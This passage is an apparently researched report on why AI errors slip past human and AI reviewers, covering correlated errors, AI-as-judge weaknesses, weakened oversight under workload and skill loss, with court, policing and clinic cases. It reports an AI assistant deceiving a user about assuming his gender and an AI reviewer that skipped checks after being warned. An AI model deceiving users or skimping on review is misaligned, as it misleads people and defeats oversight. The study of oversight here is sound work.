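The model predicts that checking grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and on average it did, by about 1.5 lookups each time the error rate doubled. The model also predicts that each reviewer adjusts gradually, but in 96% of cases the reviewer looked up nothing or everything. At a stated error rate of 2%, three quarters of reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, where neither choice had much advantage over the other, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% and above all of them did.

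The results also didn't show the small, constant rate of uncaught errors that the model predicts wherever reviewers check. The AI reviewer caught every error at error rates of 10% and above, because nine lookups exhaust the search. Lijo planted no errors at 2% and only one at 5%, so the experiment didn't measure the uncaught error rate at those levels. The reviewer's habits imply that it would rise from roughly 1.5% at an error rate of 2% to roughly 2% at 5%, then fall to zero at 10%.

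The prediction about overtrust held. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure instead of none. It corrected every error exposed by a line it looked at, so it missed errors only by not looking. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

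In Lijo's model, overrating an AI that makes many errors wastes more time than underrating it. Suppose again that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if nobody catches it. When the true error rate is above about 8.5%, believing the AI is ten times better than it is wastes 33.5 minutes per task, counting the damage from uncaught errors. Believing it is ten times worse wastes 7 minutes. At a true error rate of 2%, overrating the AI wastes only about 2.5 minutes. An office that doesn't know its model's error rate risks losing more time by trusting it too much, so it should want good evidence before it stops checking. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, it would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding a mistake.

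All these results come from one AI model that did the calculations in its instructions. They are useful for anyone building a pipeline of AI reviewers, but they're weak evidence about people, who rarely know how many minutes an error would lose them.

### Liability, reputation and duty

A doctor or lawyer might object that nobody pays professionals R per correct output. They can be sued or lose their reputation or licence, and many would check carefully even without those risks. The objection is reasonable, but these motives work differently.

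Liability and reputation raise the stakes. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker gains when the task succeeds and loses when it fails, and the AI's error rate multiplies both. A larger penalty therefore keeps reviewers careful at lower error rates, but their care still depends on the error rate. Duty can be different, because a conscientious reviewer values the checking itself. If each unit of effort brings satisfaction worth d, the best effort becomes (Rp + d)/k, which falls only to d/k as errors become very rare. The table compares the original reviewer with one who has ten times as much to lose and one who has the original stakes plus a sense of duty, with d/k = 0.5.

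| Model's error rate | u, original reviewer | u, ten times the stakes | u, original stakes plus duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 0% | 1.25% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.095% | 0.05% |

Liability is very effective while errors are fairly common but almost useless once they are rare. Duty still halves the uncaught errors when the error rate is 0.1%. With stakes ten times as high, u still rises and then falls as errors become rarer, but it peaks at an error rate of 1% and never exceeds 0.5%, a level many institutions could tolerate.

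Knowledge at Wharton claims that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when an AI rarely fails. This claim is an inference from the economics, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the sense of duty is in any profession that uses AI.

Penalties don't guarantee checking, as the record of American lawyers shows. In a widely reported case in June 2023, a New York court imposed a $5,000 fine over a filing with precedents that ChatGPT had invented, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions. Of the US decisions in the database, Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. These figures can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its citations properly.

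They are also poor evidence for the effort model. Legal research tools are often wrong, and looking up a citation takes minutes. A lawyer who knew this and had a career to protect would check every citation. Many lawyers in the database probably thought the tool was far more reliable than it was, like Lijo's misinformed reviewer.

Courts are now trying to make checking itself a duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. The rule applies however rarely the AI invents authorities, but if a judge learns of a breach only when an invented case turns up, the expected penalty for not checking still falls as the error rate falls. To prevent this, an institution has to observe the checking, for instance by logging whether the reviewer opened each source. Huang and colleagues find that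 more workers verify the AI's output when observable checking is rewarded, though staff can open a file without reading it.

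## Errors that the model and the reviewer share

The reviewers in the last two sections missed more errors because they got tired, trusted the model too much or tried to save effort. The miss rate can also rise when reviewers work exactly as before, because improving a model tends to remove its most visible mistakes first, like the misspelt names in the housing office's letters. People and AI systems also tend to fail on the same tasks. In a study from October 2026, people judged 62.5% of items correctly overall, but only 36.7% of the items that an AI model had got wrong. A second AI model is often even more likely than a person to fail where the first one did.

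### Obvious and subtle errors

Suppose a model makes two kinds of error. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, whichever model produced them. Per 1,000 outputs, an old and a new model then compare like this:

| | Old model's errors | Uncaught | New model's errors | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Subtle | 20 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 20 | 12.5 |

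A manager who applies the old miss rate of 24% will forecast 20 × 24% = 4.8 uncaught errors, but 12.5 get through, 2.6 times as many. The miss rate has risen to 62.5%, although reviewers still catch each kind of error at the same rate.

Uncaught errors still fell by almost half. If reviewers keep catching the same share of each kind of error, more errors can get through with a new model only if it makes more errors of some kind. For example, if the new model made 5 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, 24.5 would get through, slightly more than with the old model, even though total errors had fallen from 100 to 35. That could happen if the model learned to give plausible reasons for answers that used to look wrong.

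Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect with AI checkers. They had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. At those rates, the stronger model would have to make less than 39% as many errors as the weak one for fewer of them to get past the checker. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the difference was not just due to the stronger model's errors being on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

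Checking also removed much of the better model's advantage. On one set of 181 maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o removed the solutions it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. These models are old and mostly small, but *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern on harder maths with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as checkers. Both found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models tested, than in each other's. These experiments are only indirect evidence about human reviewers, who may find different errors obvious.

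### The covariance rule

Errors don't have to fall into two neat kinds for this to matter. For each task x, let p(x) be the chance that the model gets it wrong and m(x) the chance that reviewers would miss the error if it did. The uncaught error rate is the average of p(x) × m(x) over all tasks, and

average of p(x) × m(x) = (average of p(x)) × (average of m(x)) + covariance of p(x) and m(x)

The covariance is positive if reviewers are more likely to miss errors on the tasks where the model is more likely to make them, and negative if they are less likely to miss errors on those tasks.

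Suppose half of the housing office's letters are simple and half are complicated. The model gets 2% of the simple ones wrong and 18% of the complicated ones, and staff would miss 10% of the errors in simple letters and 50% in complicated ones. Multiplying the averages, 10% and 30%, gives an uncaught error rate of 3%. The true rate is the average of 2% × 10% and 18% × 50%, which is 4.6%. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is the covariance between the model's error rate and the staff's miss rate.

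The identity u = p × m still holds. In it, m is the miss rate on the errors the model actually makes, which is 46% here. The 30% figure is the staff miss rate the office would measure if it put mistakes into letters at random.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the rule to radiologists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. In their illustrative example, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. The software fails to mark 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Radiologists miss 14% of easy cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't. They miss 40% of difficult cancers when the software marks them and 90% when it doesn't. Overall, they miss 18.9% of cancers.

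The software's designers can then make it ten times more reliable on one kind of cancer:

| | Cancers the software fails to mark | Cancers the radiologist misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |

The first improvement cuts the software's failures by more than half, so it looks better in a test of the software alone. But it hardly helps patients, because radiologists already found most of those cancers without it. The second improvement prevents about eight times as many missed cancers. Strigini and colleagues assume that radiologists respond to the software's marks as they did before, and warn that a large improvement might make them less attentive.

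### People's errors with and without AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of whether people and AI models fail on the same tasks. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items, mostly of kinds that matter for overseeing AI. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which answer to a factual question was right. The researchers chose tasks that AI models often got wrong, so the error rates are much higher than in most offices.

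Raters worked under one of three conditions. Some had no AI help. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked through subtasks set out by Gemini 3 Flash, with its high-confidence answers already filled in. Three people rated each item in each condition, and the answer with the most votes counted as the human answer.

The table compares unaided raters with raters who saw Sonnet's candidates. "Right" and "wrong" for Sonnet refer to an answer it gave separately, not to the candidates it showed raters. The last two rows follow from the published figures.

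| | No AI help | Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Human answer right where Sonnet was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Human answer right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Both wrong, share of all items | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 13.0% | 13.3% |

Even without help, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of items, 1.7 times the rate that independent errors would produce. The covariance, which is the difference between the last two rows, was 9.0 percentage points without help and 14.3 with it. The candidates barely changed overall accuracy, but they removed over 40% of the cases in which people could have corrected Sonnet.

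Gemini's subtasks had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

In one example, an AI assistant had given a user an answer that assumed he was male, and then told him it had no information about his gender. All three raters without help correctly judged this to be deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included that judgement, but also the argument that the assistant was simply being truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them chose the wrong answer. Across the deception tasks, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

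These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may be due to who took part. Pooling ratings by vote also makes the results less like the work of a single reviewer, and it can distort comparisons. In an early version of the data, the group without help looked better on one set of questions only because it had about seven voters per question instead of three, so the researchers removed the extra ratings. But the main pattern doesn't depend on voting. Averaged across the eight sets of tasks, individual raters who had Sonnet's candidates were 12.6 points less accurate on the items it got wrong than raters who didn't.

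The raters were also answering questions rather than reviewing finished work, so their error rates don't measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. A reviewer might notice a mistake in someone else's answer to a question they would have gotten wrong, or be persuaded by a wrong answer to one they would have gotten right.

On 12.7% of all items, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. A system that always picked whichever of them was right would therefore have been 78.0% accurate, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But Shi and colleagues could not build such a system. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, and the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source for every item.

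### When another AI model does the checking

Shi and colleagues found that a second model is a less independent reviewer of a model's work than a person is. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people working without help corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

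Other researchers have found the same tendency in much larger collections of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

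The problem is stronger in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

It is possible to turn that correlation into a rough miss rate. If two models each err with probability q and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

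q + ρ(1 − q)

If the second model's error rate (q) is 8% and its errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.56 with the first model's, it would also be wrong on about 60% of the first model's errors. An office that assumed it would miss only 8% of them would therefore expect far too few uncaught errors. Small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. By a similar calculation, such a model would be wrong on roughly 45% of a leading model's errors. It would catch more of them than another leading model would, but it would also wrongly flag about a third of the right answers.

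Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because when an entry is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the key at random and found little effect, but they tested this on the open-weight models, which err often. A few wrong entries matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate that a panel of n judges is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. This gives 1.4 for these three. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula on nine somewhat older models from seven families and got 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

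A model checking its own answers is the least independent reviewer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A checker that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would then accept 50% to 79% of its own. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) likewise reports that a reviewer from another model family did at least as well as self-review on every measure of what happened after a rejection.

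### Why correlated checks can still be worth having

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed having several teams write the same program independently and using the majority's output. In the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) recounts the standard explanation that different teams find the same cases difficult. It adds that if teams were made to work in different ways, their programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which corresponds to a negative covariance.

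*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It would have reduced the average to less than one if the programs had failed independently. The correlation limited the gain, but cutting failures by two thirds is still useful.

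A reviewer that shares some of the model's blind spots can still catch more errors than a person who misses most of them for other reasons. In one study, for example, the automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. But the study's software had inserted those commands, so the result doesn't show how many of the agent's own mistakes the check would catch.

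Reviews of scientific papers give similar evidence. In *PRISM* (2026), the most thorough AI reviewer found 64.4% of the critical flaws on a pooled list, while human reviews found 31.1%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that the AI reviewer reported were not real. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so they shared only some of their blind spots. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems detected 57–73% of even the subtlest planted errors.

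All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest flaws for both human readers and AI models to spot in a chain of reasoning, probably because there is nothing on the page to point to.

People are nevertheless better at noticing some omissions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Comments about missing content made up 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers'. When three AI reviewers looked at changes that people had already reviewed, together they raised only 6.9% of the people's 1,912 concerns. That test would not count problems that only the AI reviewers found, but it suggests that an office that replaced its staff with AI checkers would lose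 a kind of scrutiny that adding more AI checkers would not restore.

### Choosing a second reviewer

In the example at the start of this section, the first reviewers of the new model's work miss 0.5 obvious and 12 subtle errors per 1,000 outputs. If the office adds a second reviewer with the same strengths, who catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, about 9.7 errors will remain. If it instead adds one who catches only 10% of obvious errors but 50% of subtle ones, about 6.5 will remain.

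On the old model's errors, the first candidate would have caught 76% and the second 18%, so a manager who chose by past performance would wrongly choose the first. A program that checks every rent figure against a database may be a reviewer of the second type. It ignores spelling and tone, but it finds a wrong rent however convincing the rest of the letter is.

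## How organisations change the work when models improve

So far, the housing office has mostly given each new model the same kinds of letter and had the same staff check them. A manager who trusts the new model will probably change this. The office may give it more letters and harder ones, allow staff less time to read each draft, and train fewer people who could write the letter themselves. These changes affect how many mistakes reach tenants without changing the model's score on a developer's tests, and together they can outweigh the benefit of a better model. How often this happens is unclear, because most of the evidence is arithmetic and theory.

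### More letters and harder letters

Extra volume can outweigh a lower error rate. If a new model cuts an office's uncaught error rate from 2% to 1%, but the office sends 3,000 letters a month instead of 1,000, the number of bad letters rises from 20 to 30 a month.

Whether tenants are worse off depends on where the extra 2,000 letters came from. If staff used to write them by hand and got 3% wrong, the number of wrong letters has fallen from 60 to 20. If nobody used to send them, tenants now get 1,980 correct letters and 20 wrong ones that they would not have received before.

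Harder work can raise the rate itself. In the earlier example, the model made errors in 2% of simple letters and 18% of complicated ones, and staff missed 10% of the errors in simple letters and 50% of those in complicated ones. Suppose a fifth of the model's letters were complicated, because the manager gave most complicated letters to experienced staff. The uncaught error rate was then 1.96%. A new model makes half as many errors on each kind of letter, so the manager lets complicated letters make up half of its work. The uncaught error rate rises to 2.3%, although staff miss the same share of errors on each kind of letter as before. With the old mix, it would have fallen to 0.98%.

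### A fixed number of reviewer hours

Reviewers' time doesn't grow with the model's output. If reviewers have 40 hours a week between them and need 10 minutes per draft, they can examine 240 drafts a week. If the model produces 720 drafts a week, either two thirds go unread or each gets 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

Lijo's search model gives a rough estimate of the consequences. The figures below assume that finding an error takes five minutes on average and that the new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%.

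| | Wrong drafts | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 240 drafts, 10 minutes each | 24 | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| New model, 240 drafts, 10 minutes each | 12 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| New model, 720 drafts, 3 minutes 20 seconds each | 36 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| New model, 720 drafts, a third read for 10 minutes | 36 | 10.4 | 25.6 |

With three times the drafts and the same staff, nearly six times as many errors get through as with the old model, even if staff use the better of the two methods. The new model's error rate would have to be below 0.9% to bring that number of errors back to 3.2.

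Skimming every draft works better here because staff find the most errors in the first minutes of a search. That changes if each check requires a fixed amount of setup time. If staff need three minutes to open the tenant's file, a short check leaves only 20 seconds for searching, and about 34 errors get through, compared with 27 if they read a third of the drafts properly.

The manager may not notice the problem, because staff corrected about 21 drafts a week with the old model and correct 17 or 18 with the new one, which looks like progress. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions in general respond to the errors they observe, not the ones they miss.

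Naito's paper is about places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. If the review work they receive grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before the work exceeds their capacity. Slowing the growth helps more, so Naito proposes a cap on the work an institution accepts for review. The growth rates are assumptions, and the argument applies less to a housing office or hospital, where the number of tenants or patients limits the work.

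There is some evidence of this pressure. Naito cites a jump in Japanese patent applications to 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. Naito also cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The research concerns promotions, not AI, but it shows how having less time affects the same kind of reviewer. Police in Oakland, California, went further and switched off a whole category of alerts, according to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026).

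### Workers who overrate the AI

The workers in Qi and Wang's model, as mentioned earlier, use the time they save on checking to take on more projects. Each project needs a fixed setup time t₀ and a review time t that the worker chooses. The AI fails with probability p, and the worker then misses the error with probability e^(−t). In C hours, the number of successful projects is

(1 − p × e^(−t)) × C / (t + t₀)

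In Qi and Wang's paper, p equals e^(−αs). Workers can infer the AI's scale, s, from its version or price, but they have to guess α, which measures how much scale helps with their particular work.

A worker who knows α gets the most successes by choosing t so that t + t₀ + 1 = e^t / p. The share of projects that fail is then

u = p × e^(−t) = 1 / (t + t₀ + 1)

As the AI improves, the worker reviews its output less, and the error rate after review rises. This continues until the worker stops reviewing altogether. From then on, the final error rate equals the AI's own error rate and falls as the AI improves.

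The table applies the formula to a 40-hour week, with 20 minutes of setup per project and an average of five minutes to find an error. The overrating worker believes α is three times its true value, and so mistakes an AI that fails 60% of the time for one that fails 22%.

| AI's error rate | Accurate worker: right | Accurate worker: wrong | Overrating worker: right | Overrating worker: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
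| 100% (no help) | 69 | 12 | 69 | 12 |
| 80% | 72 | 13 | 70 | 24 |
| 60% | 76 | 14 | 53 | 64 |
| 50% | 78 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 96 | 24 | 96 | 24 |
| 10% | 108 | 12 | 108 | 12 |

The worker who rates the AI accurately always gets more right with a better AI, although the number they get wrong doubles before it falls. The worker who overrates the AI gets fewer right with one that fails 60% of the time than with no AI at all. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. They prove that it occurs over some range of scale whenever workers overrate the AI by more than a certain factor, which depends on the setup time. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from a larger one, but more slowly.

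The paradox appears in this example only at error rates far above what most offices would accept, partly because a failed project in the model earns nothing but also loses nothing. Even the accurate worker therefore stops checking once the error rate falls to 20%, so overrating makes no difference below that. A hospital, where a missed error can have serious consequences, would want its staff to keep checking at much lower error rates, so overrating could do harm at those rates too. Qi and Wang have not tested the model on real workers.

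They give reasons to expect workers to keep overrating AI. New models arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and some employers judge staff by how much they use AI. One remedy they study is correcting workers' beliefs. Another is charging workers part of the AI's running cost, so that they take on fewer projects and spend longer checking each one.

### Losing the ability to check

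An office that has AI write its letters may eventually have nobody who can tell a good letter from a bad one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier studies, argues that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a mathematical model of how an organisation loses and rebuilds checking skill.

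Their organisation has staff and an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Part of the staff's skill fades in each period, and practice and training replace some of it later. The skill and the checker's evidence add up:

d′² = baseline + staff skill + checker

Here d′ is the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, and the baseline is what people can detect without special training. A better checker makes staff skill less valuable while the checker is working. Raising staff skill from 2 to 3 increases the share of errors caught by about 7.5 percentage points with a weak checker (contributing 2.25), but by only about 0.1 points with a strong one (contributing 16). The organisation therefore pays for less practice, even though it bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skill will fade.

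Gan and Gan's simulation gives these results after the checker has worked for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long run that includes failures, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weak checker. But during failures it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%. These averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If a software update both disables the checker and introduces new mistakes, the strong checker's advantage will be smaller.

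Retraining staff after a failure doesn't solve the problem, because training takes time. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to work, they must start with 1.37 times the skill they need. Accepting more false alarms works faster. If the organisation with the strong checker lets its staff wrongly flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%.

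Better technology can erode skill in this model, but some tools make an expert's judgement more valuable, which gives the organisation a reason to train more. Under Gan and Gan's formula, a better checker can have this effect only if the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of good work. Once the checker and the baseline evidence alone catch half the errors, a better checker always reduces the return on skill. Even then, skill may survive if it fades slowly in that kind of work, or if cheap exercises replace the lost practice. The formula treats people and the checker as independent sources of evidence, so it overstates what they can do together if they miss the same errors.

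The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan cite a study of several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with lost skill, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Studies of airline pilots link recent practice to better manual flying, but they don't prove that the practice caused the improvement either.

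Some regulators already require workers to keep practising. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An office could similarly have staff write or check some letters without AI. Nobody seems to have measured how far institutions have cut reviewer training because of better models, so this change is the least certain of those described here.

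### Invented citations in court filings

AI-invented citations in court filings are among the best-documented errors to pass an institution's checks. Charlotin's database of court decisions about them contained 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025). It had grown to an estimated 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The number of cases thus increased thirteenfold in just over a year, during which AI models improved.

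Like the earlier figures for US lawyers, this count can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If ten times as many filings used AI and the uncaught error rate halved, the count would still rise fivefold. The database also leaves out any invented case that nobody notices, and courts may now be finding more errors because they look for them, with the help of automated citation checkers such as one that Charlotin sells.

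The total also combines filings that had different levels of checking, because it includes people who represented themselves and had no lawyer to review their work. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) covers only US lawyers, but by its own account the sample is not comprehensive and went out of date almost immediately.

The count does show that some of the work of checking has moved to the courts. Judges have complained that invented citations distract them from the merits of cases. Academic publishing has something closer to a rate. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. An estimate for lawyers would need a similar denominator, such as a random sample of filings with every citation checked.

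### Licence-plate alerts in Roseville

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and alert the police when one matches a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 of these alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 71% came from misread plates. Business Insider obtained the records, and Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) summarises them. In one case, the software kept misreading a 9 as an 8 and flagging the same innocent driver.

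The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all plates read. Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group. Both figures could be true of the same camera, because false alerts can easily outnumber true ones when the cars being sought are rare. Suppose a million cars pass, 50 of them stolen, and the camera misreads 7% of all plates. It will correctly flag about 46 stolen cars. If one in 600 of the 70,000 misread plates matches a plate on the list, the camera will also produce about 117 false alerts, or 72% of the total.

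Roseville's figure may not apply elsewhere. Flock says the city used older hardware and asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends. The alerts also can't show how many stolen cars the cameras failed to flag, though police complained in emails about repeated missed reads.

Accounts differ on how well officers caught the false alerts. Roseville's policy required them to verify a plate before acting, and the city says no misread led to a stop or an arrest. But *Rules Of The Road*, a blog post from the consulting firm Forrester, argues that the city failed to enforce its policy. It quotes a dispatch supervisor who said of a recurring false match, "It's easier at this point we have it memorized."

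That remark is weak evidence that false alerts got through, since the supervisor had evidently recognised this one. But it suggests another danger, that a dispatcher who dismissed the alert from memory would have let the stolen car go if it had actually driven past. There were only about two alerts a day, so officers probably had time to check each one, but the city's statement can't replace an independent audit of what they did.

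An error can survive the kind of verification that Roseville relied on, as happened in Los Angeles. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) covered August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made more than 210 million reads. Officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate matches for cars that turned out not to be stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. (The article says police pulled over all 161 drivers, but the passage it quotes from the review says only that officers accepted the matches.) In many cases, nobody had removed the plate from the list of stolen cars after the owner got the car back, so an officer who compared the plate with the alert would have found that they matched.

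## What field trials found about errors and outcomes

Most of the reviewers described so far, including the police officers who verified licence-plate alerts, were checking a machine's output. In the strongest field trials, the AI was used differently. At a chain of Kenyan clinics, a language model read clinicians' notes during each visit and warned them about likely mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In Swedish breast screening, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. But a later trial at the Kenyan clinics did not show that patients had better outcomes, and none of these trials tested what happens when the AI improves.

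### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship. In 2024 Penda gave these clinicians a button for requesting a language model's feedback, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 it introduced a new version, AI Consult, which runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it alone.

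OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis, then added anaemia to the diagnosis after the model flagged it in the patient's blood test.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

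| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period, from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that when clinicians had the tool, treatment errors, as judged by the panel, fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

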